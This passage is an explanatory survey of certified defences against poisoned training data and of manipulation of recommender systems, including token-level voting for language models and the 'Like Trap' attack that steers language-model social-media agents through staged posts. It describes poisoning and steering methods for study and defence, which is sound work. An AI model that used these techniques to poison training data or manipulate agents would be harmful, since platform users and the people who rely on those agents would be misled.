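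Their other results concern an attacker who poisons a constant share of the tasks. If the poison is random noise of limited size that averages to zero, a suitable defence still converges. But if the poison consistently shifts the data in one direction, even by a limited amount, then on some problems no method of the kind they study, which penalises large departures from the previous model, can guarantee convergence. A simple average has the same weakness. Noise cancels out over time, but shifting one task in ten by one unit leaves the average permanently wrong by 0.1. An attacker who can keep shifting the data in this way doesn't need to plan ahead.

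## What can be proved about a model trained on a poisoned stream?

Researchers judge most defences for data streams by how well they hold up against known attacks, so a new attack may still get through. A certificate, like Kloft and Laskov's limit for centroid detectors, also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. For a classifier, it usually concerns a single prediction. It might guarantee that the model will still label a certain photograph "ship" after an attacker adds any nine examples to the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, and it gives no protection if the attacker exceeds the bounds it was proved for.

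### A vote that survives a few bad examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing an example affects only one model.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction survives

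$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the data, or one fewer in some cases where a tie is possible. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "ship", 11 vote "aeroplane" and the rest are split among other labels. After nine changes, "ship" still leads by at least 21 to 20, but a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

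The table shows results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes that at least half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

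A prediction can be guaranteed against at most half as many changes as there are models, so guarding against many changes requires many models. But each model then learns from less data, and on harder problems the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely train on all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, the predictions for half the CIFAR-10 photographs are then guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels, and accuracy is 89 per cent.

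*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence of this kind, so there may not be much more to gain.

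### Voting on every word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token in turn. They distinguish *stability*, meaning the attacker can't change the output at all, from *validity*, meaning the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output.

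Validity is often much easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 11 votes for "Sorry", 9 for "I" and none for "Sure". An attacker who controls two models can make "I" win outright. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker must control eight, because "Sure" has to overtake both other words.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small language model to call software tools, each on 100 examples, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For half the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the result of the vote, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without this training. But running the models one after another on a single graphics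 processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

The guarantees were weaker for models trained on human preferences, where only 20 models voted. With plain voting, the part of a reply certified to be stable averaged about six tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. But the vote worked much better against an existing attack that manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data, cutting its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent in the worst case. With that much poison, practically every model's data contain some, so the certificate guarantees nothing and the protection is only empirical.

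### Limiting months instead of examples

A certificate against 249 poisoned examples is little use if the attacker can post a 250th. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker can often easily keep posting online or pose as many users. Starting the attack earlier is harder, because the attacker can't go back in time. Wang and Feizi therefore allow any number of poisoned examples but limit the attack's timing.

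Every example has a date on which it became available. If data collection ends in period $t_{\text{end}}$, and the attacker's first and last changes have dates $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$, then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

The key assumption is that attackers can't backdate data. They may block an honest post and submit it later, but they can't change anything dated before the attack began. A collector that records when it first sees each item doesn't have to trust anyone else's dates, but it must treat a later edit as a new item.

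Wang and Feizi's defence, *temporal aggregation*, trains one new model in each period on the data from the last $n$ periods, without retraining older models. The latest $k$ models then vote on each prediction.

In this example, eleven models, each trained on a different month of news headlines ($n = 1$ and $k = 11$), vote on the category of a new headline. The models from months 1 to 9 vote "politics", and those from months 10 and 11 vote "world news". The attacker wants "world news" to win.

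| Attack | Models the attacker controls in the worst case | Remaining votes for "politics" | Most votes "world news" can get | Does "politics" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began in month 7 (earliness 5) | Months 7 to 11 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Began in month 6 (earliness 6) | Months 6 to 11 | 5 | 6 | Not guaranteed |
| Lasted 3 months at any time | Any three in a row from months 1 to 9 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
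| Lasted 4 months at any time | Any four in a row from months 1 to 9 | 5 | 6 | Not guaranteed |

The prediction survives five poisoned months if they are the latest five, but only three if the attacker can choose which months to poison. The latest five include two months whose models already vote "world news", so poisoning those gains the attacker nothing. These limits hold however many false headlines each poisoned month contains.

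If each model trained on three months of data instead of one, a two-month attack would reach four models and could change the result. In general, when each model trains on $n$ periods of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ periods reaches up to $\tau+n-1$ models. Limits on earliness don't have this problem, because data from the last $\tau$ periods can reach only the last $\tau$ models.

The guarantee fails against an attacker who started early enough. Even if all $k$ models agree, someone who has been poisoning the data for more than half of the last $k$ periods may control most of the votes. With 24 monthly models, that takes just over a year. Adding older models would extend the protection, but they fit current data less well.

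Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. They predicted the categories of headlines from each of the last 35 months using only earlier data. The *robust fraction* is the share of headlines that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given length. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the robust fraction was sizable for attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

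The task was hard even without an attack. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09 per cent of headlines correctly, and voting was only slightly less accurate. The robust fraction therefore can't be much above one half. Training on the last twelve months instead of one reduced accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 per cent but raised it on travel from 52 to 62 per cent, so the best amount of history depends on the subject.

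Wang and Feizi simulated no attacks and assumed that the headlines were clean. But the calculation also works on data that may already be poisoned, where it gives the least time a past attack would have needed to change a given prediction.

### An attacker who never stops

If a small share of a system's users are malicious for as long as it runs, their data will eventually reach every model in a voting ensemble. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Bose, Lessard and colleagues, certifies learners against this kind of attacker. In each round, the new data point comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$ and is honest otherwise. The attacker sees the model's parameters $\theta$ and may submit any point $z$ from an allowed set $\mathcal A$.

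Bose and colleagues contrast this attacker with Wang and Feizi's, who they say poisons a finished dataset all at once. But the voting proofs cover every dataset an attacker could produce within the limits, so they also hold if the attacker watches the models and chooses each example in response, as long as the honest data stay the same. The new certificate matters mainly because it places no limit on how long the attack lasts.

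The model's next parameters $\theta'$ depend only on its current parameters and the new data point, not on earlier parameters, so the parameters form a *Markov process*. In the long run, under any attack plan, the model spends a certain fraction of its time at each combination of parameters and poison. The average harm is a weighted sum of these fractions, and the fractions must balance because the model enters each state as often as it leaves it.

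Finding the shares that do the most harm is a *linear programme*, although one with infinitely many unknowns. Every linear programme has a *dual* problem whose solutions limit the original from above. Here, each candidate solution is a function $\lambda$ of the parameters. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm done when the parameters are $\theta$, the theorem states that for any function $\lambda$,

$$\text{average harm} \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\; z\in\mathcal A} \Bigl(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb E\bigl[\lambda(\theta') \mid \theta, z\bigr] - \lambda(\theta)\Bigr).$$

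We can think of $\lambda(\theta)$ as the future harm stored in a model. An attacker who quietly prepares a model for a later collapse does little harm now but raises $\lambda$. Let $B$ be the right-hand side. In every round, the harm plus the expected rise in $\lambda$ is at most $B$. Summing over all rounds cancels every $\lambda$ except the first and the last. If $\lambda$ stays bounded, their difference becomes negligible when divided by a large number of rounds, so the average harm is at most $B$.

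### The limit for an average

Suppose the learner estimates an average with the rule $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Honest data have mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the attacker's points must lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the harm is the squared error $\theta^2$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta^2/\eta$, the expression inside the large brackets becomes

$$(1-\eta)(2\epsilon z\theta - \theta^2) + \eta\bigl(\epsilon z^2 + (1-\epsilon)s^2\bigr).$$

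It is largest when $\theta = \epsilon z$ and $z$ is at the edge of its range, so

$$\text{average squared error} \;\le\; (1-\eta)\,\epsilon^2R^2 + \eta\bigl(\epsilon R^2 + (1-\epsilon)s^2\bigr).$$

With 5 per cent poison, $R = 10$, $s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.307. An attacker who never looks at the model and always submits 10 causes an average squared error of 0.279, so watching the model can increase the harm by at most about 10 per cent in this problem. Lowering the learning rate brings the limit down towards 0.25 but not below it, because replacing 5 per cent of the data with tens shifts the average by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

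For data with many dimensions, Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for $\lambda$ and find the best one by computer. They also report that adding suitably shaped random noise to the updates made a 20-dimensional estimate much more accurate under attack. This is surprising because noise can only raise the limit in their formula. The improvement may depend on the attack they simulated.

The method extends to linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the parameters within a known distance of zero. In tests on pairs of image classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned, none of the three kinds of attack tried did more harm than the certificate's upper limit. On HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of language model answers, both the certificates and the attacks showed that badly chosen training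 settings left the learner vulnerable.

In all these tests, a pretrained network reduced each image or answer to 30 main features, and only a linear model on top of it learned from the stream. The certificate also assumes that clean data always come from the same distribution. It limits only the long-run average, so it gives little protection against a brief disaster, such as one ruinous round in a million.

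### Unlimited examples with correct labels

An attacker who can't falsify labels may still choose confusing examples. For instance, an attacker can write a program whose branches are hard for a processor to predict, but the processor still observes which way each branch goes. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this situation in which the attacker may insert any number of correctly labelled examples into a stream of honest ones. The learner may decline to answer. Every mistake counts against it, but a refusal counts only when the example is honest.

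*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the best possible guarantees. Its learner keeps track of every rule that fits the labels so far and measures how much those rules leave undecided. For each new example, it calculates how much would remain undecided after each possible answer. If both answers would leave a lot undecided, it declines to answer. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more undecided.

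A mistake then cuts the indecision to at most three quarters of its previous value. The measure starts below $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way, and $\beta$ is a setting that the learner chooses. Over $T$ rounds, it declines to answer at most $2T/\beta$ honest examples on average. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = T = 1{,}000{,}000$, that means at most 480 mistakes and two refusals in a million rounds, even against an attacker who reacts to everything the learner has done.

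To calculate this measure, the learner must know the distribution of honest examples. If it doesn't, but the attacker is oblivious, it can still keep both mistakes and refusals to order $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do fundamentally better in general. Against an adaptive attacker, their bound for linear classifiers contains the factor $p^5(\ln T)^5$, where $p$ is the number of features. With ten features and a million rounds, this factor far exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

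### Certifying ordinary training

Voting requires many models, but most systems train only one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows a single model's training and calculates a region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could produce. If all the models in that region make the same prediction, the prediction is certified. The region may include many models that no attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

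Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. On three small datasets, the exact method gave useful answers where the earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy. But on one of them, with 100 training examples and a linear model, it could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when there were fewer than six false labels.

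Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the exact number of false labels needed to change a prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No method can therefore be fast in every case unless P = NP, and faster computers alone are unlikely to overcome this difficulty.

Researchers are extending certificates to other settings. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a minimum total reward for agents that learn from stored data, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses attacks that use hidden triggers.

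The table compares the main certificates. None covers a neural network that learns indefinitely while an attacker supplies a constant share of falsely labelled examples.

| Certificate | What the attacker may see | How much and how long it may act | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by parts (Levine and Feizi) | Everything | At most half as many changes as there are models, at any time | Any classifier whose training is exactly repeatable |
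| Voting on tokens (Ghitu and Wicker) | Everything | A limited number of changes, at any time | Language models, for the training stage that uses voting |
| Temporal aggregation (Wang and Feizi) | Everything | Any number of changes, but only recently or for a short time | Any classifier whose training is exactly repeatable |
| Dual function (Bose and colleagues) | The model in every round | A fixed share of examples, without end | Estimates of an average, and linear classifiers |
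| Declining to answer (Blanchard and colleagues) | All past rounds, if the learner knows the distribution of honest data | Any number of correctly labelled examples, throughout | Sets of rules with a finite VC dimension |
| Reachable parameters (Sosnin and colleagues, 2025) | Everything | A limited number of examples, or limited changes to them, in one training run | Models trained by gradient descent |
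| Exact optimisation (Sosnin and colleagues, 2026) | Everything | A limited number of examples in one training run with a fixed order | So far, small linear models |

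## How are recommender systems steered, and can the damage be limited?

Most recommender systems use *collaborative filtering*, which recommends things that people with similar tastes liked. The system needs only a table of who rated, clicked on or bought what, not descriptions of the products. Anyone who can open an account can add a row to this table, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the system.

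### Influence through imitation

*Nearest-neighbour* filtering finds the accounts whose past ratings are most like yours and averages their ratings of things you haven't tried. Suppose a bookshop has 10,000 real customers, of whom 100 are beekeepers. An attacker opens 100 fake accounts, copies the ratings that beekeepers typically give, and adds five stars for a worthless book about bees. The fake accounts are 1 per cent of the total but half of those that resemble a beekeeper. If every real beekeeper has given the book one star, the shop predicts that the next beekeeper will give it three, and if none of them has rated it, the shop predicts five.

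The copied ratings, harmless in themselves, give the false one weight, much as the lying adviser's good advice in the small rounds gave weight to its later lie. The adviser needed ten rounds to earn trust, but a fake account can do it in an evening, because this method compares only the ratings and doesn't measure whether an account's past ratings helped anyone.

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) mentions that after someone manipulated Amazon's recommender system, it recommended a sex manual for gay men to customers who looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist.

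Sceptics have pointed out that an attacker usually needs at least 1 per cent of all accounts to have a noticeable effect, which is 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) lowered this to 0.05 per cent, or 500 accounts, in *IndirectAD*. Their attacker picks a "trigger" item that the targeted users are likely to accept anyway. The fake accounts promote the trigger and also interact with the item the attacker wants to sell, so the system learns to associate the two. The attacker uses a substitute model trained on public data to choose the trigger and refine the fake accounts.

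The attack had a small effect in a test on Amazon book data. When fake accounts made up 0.1 per cent of the total, the promoted book reached the top 20 recommendations of 1.14 per cent of the targeted users. With 0.05 per cent, it reached the top 20 of 0.38 per cent of them. The most similar earlier attack reached none of them in either case.

### Leading a user on, post by post

Other attackers learn from the system's reactions. PoisonRec (2020) used reinforcement learning to choose which items its fake accounts clicked. It treated the recommender as a black box, and its reward was the number of times the system then showed the target items.

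In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) designed an attack that unfolds over hundreds of rounds, although the attacker acts only once. The victims are language-model agents like those that can now run a person's social media account. The attacker knows the victim's profile and publishes 200 posts at the start, divided into five stages. Posts in the first stage closely match the profile, and each later stage matches it a little less.

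The recommender, adapted from a social network simulator called OASIS, scores each post by how similar it is to the user's profile and to the last five posts the user liked:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to profile} \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recent likes}).$$

In each round, the recommender takes the 100 highest-scoring posts and shows the agent ten of them at random. The attacker exploits the second factor. In one of the paper's examples, the 100th most similar ordinary post has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile, and the five stages have similarities of about 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68.

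At first, a stage-five post ranks below an ordinary post, because it scores 0.68 and the ordinary post scores 0.8. Now suppose the agent has just liked five posts from stage four, and posts in neighbouring stages have a similarity of 0.9. The stage-five post then scores $0.68 \times 1.9 = 1.29$. Under the paper's assumptions, the ordinary post has a similarity of about 0.58 to the liked posts, so it scores $0.8 \times 1.58 = 1.27$ and now ranks lower.

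The attacker can't skip the stages in between. If the agent had liked only stage-one posts, a stage-five post would need a similarity of 0.995 to them to get in. But stage-one posts have a similarity of 0.87 to the profile and stage-five posts 0.68, so the two can't be more than about 0.95 similar to each other. Chains of this kind also have a minimum similarity, about 0.59 in this example, that they can't go below.

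Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 simulated users, each with 2,000 ordinary posts and 400 rounds of browsing. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the poisoned posts and added features that tend to appeal to language models, such as a hint that the author is an expert. The table gives averages per user for six victim models.

| Model behind the agent | First round in which stage-five posts filled half the feed | Poisoned posts that became candidates despite low similarity to the profile | How many of those the agent liked |
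|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |

The stages appeared in order for all the models. Poisoned posts also took up a large part of the feed when the victim was OpenClaw, a real personal assistant program, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

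The evidence that the agents needed to be led in stages is weaker. When Xing and colleagues used only the final stage, 40 of the 50 users still came across its posts, because some ordinary posts were similar enough to lead them there. With more stages, all 50 did. The set-up may also have helped the attacker. The simulation removed each post once the agent had liked it and added no new ones, so the best matches ran out and poorer ones moved up. On a real network, new posts would keep arriving. The study measured only what the agents saw and liked, so it doesn't show whether the posts would have changed anything else they did.

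### Users who train their own feed

Many people steer recommenders from their own accounts. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people use it for two sessions. Before the second session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Participants who read that it mainly counted likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly measured listening time. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure.

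In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see later. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they feared getting too many similar ones. Others kept separate accounts for different moods. Like a patient opponent in a game, these users accept a small loss now for a gain later, but the gain they want is a better feed, which the system is supposed to provide.

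Whether users' strategic behaviour helps a platform depends on what the platform does with the data. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, modelled a platform that announces its algorithm and a user who then chooses how to behave in the long run. In their model, a platform that keeps its algorithm can gain from strategic behaviour if its interests are close enough to the user's, because the user gives it cues it would otherwise miss.

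Data from users who strategise becomes a problem when the platform uses it for something else. For example, a user might enjoy one cat video a day but skip most of them because the current algorithm would respond to a click by showing many more. If the platform develops a new algorithm that never shows more than one a day, it will wrongly infer from the old data that this user should get none. Cen and colleagues also found cases in which a platform did worse after it began to consider a wider range of possible users, which would normally improve its predictions. Switching to a signal that users don't yet know about, such as how long they pause on a post, works only until they find out. The researchers recommend removing the reason to strategise, for instance by letting users choose between several algorithms.

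Users can also act together. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, analyse grassroots campaigns in which people deliberately interact with posts they believe an algorithm is suppressing. ELLIS's *Applications of algorithmic collective action* describes a test of how fans could promote a song by placing it carefully in their playlists. A group that controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song equally common in the data, while other songs lost little. A filter that looked only for coordinated behaviour would treat these fans and the fake beekeepers alike, so some defences instead measure whether an account's ratings prove useful.

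### Influence that an account has to earn

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced the *influence limiter*, which is based on this principle, in 2007 and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008). The algorithm protects one user, or a group of users who get the same recommendations. Each account that rates items for this user or group has a reputation $R$, which starts at a small value $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will accept from them.

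Suppose the system predicts the probability that the user will like an item, and measures its error as the squared difference between that probability and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. The limiter works in four steps.

1. When an account rates an item, the system notes its current prediction $p$ and calculates the prediction $q$ it would make if it fully accepted the new rating.
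2. It moves only a fraction $\beta$ of the way from $p$ to $q$, where $\beta$ is the account's reputation or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The user tries the item and rates it.
4. The system updates the account's reputation according to whether $q$ was better than $p$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \beta\bigl[(p-y)^2 - (q-y)^2\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets can't be below −1, so an account never loses more than $\beta$, and its reputation can't become negative. Moving part of the way towards a bad prediction never adds more error than the reputation the account loses. An account's net damage over its lifetime is therefore at most its starting reputation of $c/n$, and the net damage from $n$ accounts together is at most $c$.

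In this example, an account builds a reputation by rating 31 items truthfully, then exploits it by lying about every later item. The limits are $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, so the account starts with a reputation of 0.001. Before each of its ratings, the system's estimated probability that the user will like the item is $p = 0.5$.

| Item | The account's rating | Reputation beforehand | Effect on the prediction's error |
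|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.001 | −0.0005 |
| 11 | True | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| 21 | True | 0.087 | −0.04 |
| 31 | True | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| 32 | False | 1.01 | +0.75 |
| 33 | False | 0.26 | +0.15 |
| 34 | False | 0.065 | +0.03 |

Over the first 31 items, the account reduces the total error by about 1.56. Each lie loses the account at least three quarters of its remaining reputation, so its lies can add back only about 0.94, however long it continues, and the user ends up better off than if the account had never existed.

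An attacker's account earns no reputation by repeating what others have already said, because that doesn't change the prediction. To build a reputation, the fake beekeepers would have to rate new books correctly before the real beekeepers did.

But the account has full influence when it first lies, on item 32, and its rating turns an uncertain prediction into a confident wrong one. If that item is the attacker's own product, one sale may justify the effort of 31 honest ratings. Like the learner with two advisers, the limiter does not account for the size of the stakes, and correcting for them would make accounts earn reputation much more slowly.

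Resnick and Sami also point out that the limiter holds an account responsible only for the immediate change it makes to a prediction. A false rating may also change how the system interprets later ratings, and the attacker may then profit by correcting the resulting errors. An attacker who knows the filtering algorithm can easily work out these effects in advance, and the proof doesn't cover a patient attacker who exploits them.

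### What it costs honest raters

The limiter can't distinguish honest newcomers from fake ones, so it limits the influence of both. In the example, an honest rater who was always right would also have to wait 31 items for full influence. Over those items, the system would reduce its error by 1.56, compared with 7.75 if the rater had full influence from the start, a missed improvement of about 6.2. Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles the wait to 62 items and increases the missed improvement to 13.9.

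Resnick and Sami prove that this pattern is general. The limiter discards information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater, and any system with the same protection must discard about that much in the worst case. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If a thousand accounts each rate ten items by tossing a coin, about one will be right every time. With a million accounts, about one will have a perfect record after twenty items. The system therefore can't safely rely on an honest rater until their record is longer than a fake account could produce by luck.

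The logarithm keeps the burden of protecting against large attacks fairly small, but no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone forever. Making accounts harder to open therefore helps, even if some fakes still get through.

### A reputation system for a dishonest majority

The limiter works best for a user who rates many items, because only that user's own ratings count as evidence. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that lets users pool their experience, even if most of them are malicious. In each round, a user has the chance to interact with something, such as a film, a shop or another user, and the system decides whether the interaction should go ahead.

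Christiano (2014), the first version of the paper, uses favours to illustrate the difficulty. With each favour, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains somewhat more than 1 on average, though often nothing. When Bob reports that he got nothing from Alice, he may have had bad luck, Alice may have cheated him, or he may be lying. The community gains nothing if its members never help each other, but always helping everyone leaves it open to exploitation.

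The protocol keeps a table of trust with a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of users, which is the probability that it lets them interact. All the numbers start at 1. After each round, an online learning algorithm chooses how much to lower each number (a "cut", $C$) and how much to raise it (a "join", $J$):

$$P_{\text{new}} = (1 - J - C)\,P + J.$$

This protects honest users because the learning algorithm has low regret compared with every fixed adjustment that joins all pairs inside a group and cuts the group's links to outsiders. A group therefore can't do much worse than it would have by dealing only with its own members. The same argument applies to any group, so it holds for all groups at once, including groups with opposite tastes, and nobody needs to know who is honest. The proof also requires changes to the table to be small, which makes the protocol slow.

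When two users gain different amounts from an interaction, the protocol uses a digital currency to even out the difference. Christiano found that simple versions failed because manipulators could hoard the currency until honest users had too little left to trade with each other. In the final version, each remaining unit is worth more as a user's balance falls, so no user ever runs out completely and honest users can always keep trading with each other.

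Suppose there are $N$ users and $T$ rounds, with payoffs between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The honest group's total payoff is then at most order $\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}$ below what it would have got by keeping to itself. If there are $k$ rounds for each user, each dishonest account adds at most order $\rho k^{2/3}$ to the loss. In general, no protocol can reduce this added loss per account below order $\rho\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 1{,}000$, the two bounds are about $100\rho$ and $32\rho$, ignoring constants.

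The guarantee doesn't weaken as the community grows, but it can take a long time to become useful. Suppose a favour is worth 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, for an average net gain of 0.5. If half of all users are honest, the bound guarantees them a positive average payoff after about 4,100 rounds per user, again ignoring constants. If only a tenth are honest, it takes about 64 million. The protocol may do far better in practice than the bound guarantees.

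The protocol also only accepts or rejects interactions that someone else proposes, so it can't pick the best of a hundred shops selling the same thing. It protects users who follow the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that following them is in each user's interest.

### Choosing a filter that is hard to mislead

Yan and Van Roy showed that the choice of filtering method makes a large difference to the damage, even if a site doesn't rebuild its recommender around reputations. They studied *linear* methods, whose predictions are a weighted average of those that two versions of the method would make, one trained on honest accounts alone and the other on fake accounts alone. If a share $r$ of the data is fake, the weights start at $1-r$ and $r$. Each time the user rates something, weight moves towards whichever version predicted the rating better.

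The whole method therefore gives any series of ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that the honest data alone would give it. Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. These logarithms add up over the series, so their total can't exceed $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$, however many ratings there are. After $n$ ratings, this means that

$$\text{average distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

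The bound holds even if the attackers coordinate and know all the honest data. In one example, a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80 per cent of the time without manipulation. If 10 per cent of the ratings are fake, the system can keep its average accuracy at 75 per cent or more by asking each new user to rate 21 products first. By the same formula, each new user would have to rate 139 products if half the data were fake.

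Nearest-neighbour filtering is not guaranteed to keep distortion within this bound, because a user's new ratings may push honest accounts out of the neighbourhood and leave fake ones in. In a test on Netflix film ratings with fake ratings added, its distortion was far above the bound, while that of a linear method and a similar one stayed below it.

The guarantee covers only the average distortion over many products and users. The fake beekeepers would succeed against a linear method too. Their ratings match those of real beekeepers on everything except one book, so the method can't use a beekeeper's history to favor the honest data, and the fakes keep half the weight. The average distortion stays low because most customers aren't beekeepers and most books aren't the target.

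*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a separate certificate for each user. Like the voting certificates for classifiers, it combines many models, but it trains each model on a small random group of users. If a site has 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones, a random group of 50 contains no fakes about 61 per cent of the time. For a group of 500, the figure is less than 1 per cent. Each model recommends items to the users in its group, and the system shows each user the items that the models recommended to that user most often.

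Suppose the system would recommend $N$ items to a user without an attack. Jia and colleagues calculate a number $r$ such that at least $r$ of these items remain on the list after an attacker adds up to $e$ fake accounts. The attacker may know everything about the system and give any ratings in any order, so spreading the attack over time gives no advantage. Training a model on every possible group of users is impractical, so the system trains models on a sample of groups and estimates $r$ from those. On three sets of film ratings from MovieLens, the method recommended about as well as an ordinary system when nobody attacked, and its guarantee clearly outperformed one adapted from classifiers.

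Jia and colleagues designed PORE to defend against attackers who want to make recommendations worse in general. It may not stop someone who only wants to sell a single book, because if the certificate guarantees seven out of ten recommended items, the attacker may still control the other three.

### A safety guarantee as the target

Some platforms have a "Not Interested" button, and in 2025 researchers proposed using it to guarantee that users see little unwanted content. Their *risk-controlling* recommender estimates how likely each user is to reject each item and filters out items whose risk is above a threshold. It uses past data from a sample of users to set the threshold so that the average share of rejected items stays below a chosen limit $\alpha$. It replaces the filtered items with ones the user has already seen and not rejected.

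De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, tested what happens when some users press the button on purpose. The group included several of the people who had proposed the system. They proved that if $K$ of the $Q$ users in the sample are adversaries who reject a share $r_{\text{adv}}$ of what the system recommends to them, then the expected share of unwanted items for everyone else is at most

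$$\max\Bigl\{0,\; \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\,r_{\text{adv}}\Bigr\}.$$

Adversaries can make the guarantee stricter than the platform intended by reporting harmless items. Suppose honest users would reject 0.1 per cent of items, and the platform wants to cut this by a quarter, to 0.075 per cent. If 40 adversaries in a sample of 4,000 users reject a tenth of what they see, they add 0.1 percentage points to the average rejection rate. The system would then miss its target even if honest users saw no unwanted items. It can meet the target only by also filtering out harmless items that the adversaries reported.

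De Toni and colleagues simulated such groups with data from Kuaishou, a large video platform where users rarely press the button. The strongest strategy was to report the videos with the lowest estimated risk, because the system removes those last and must first apply a stricter standard to everyone's recommendations. When 1 per cent of users joined the group and each reported at most 1 per cent of the videos they saw, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by up to 20 per cent for everyone else. When group members reported a tenth of the videos they saw, up to 80 per cent of recommendations were repeats.

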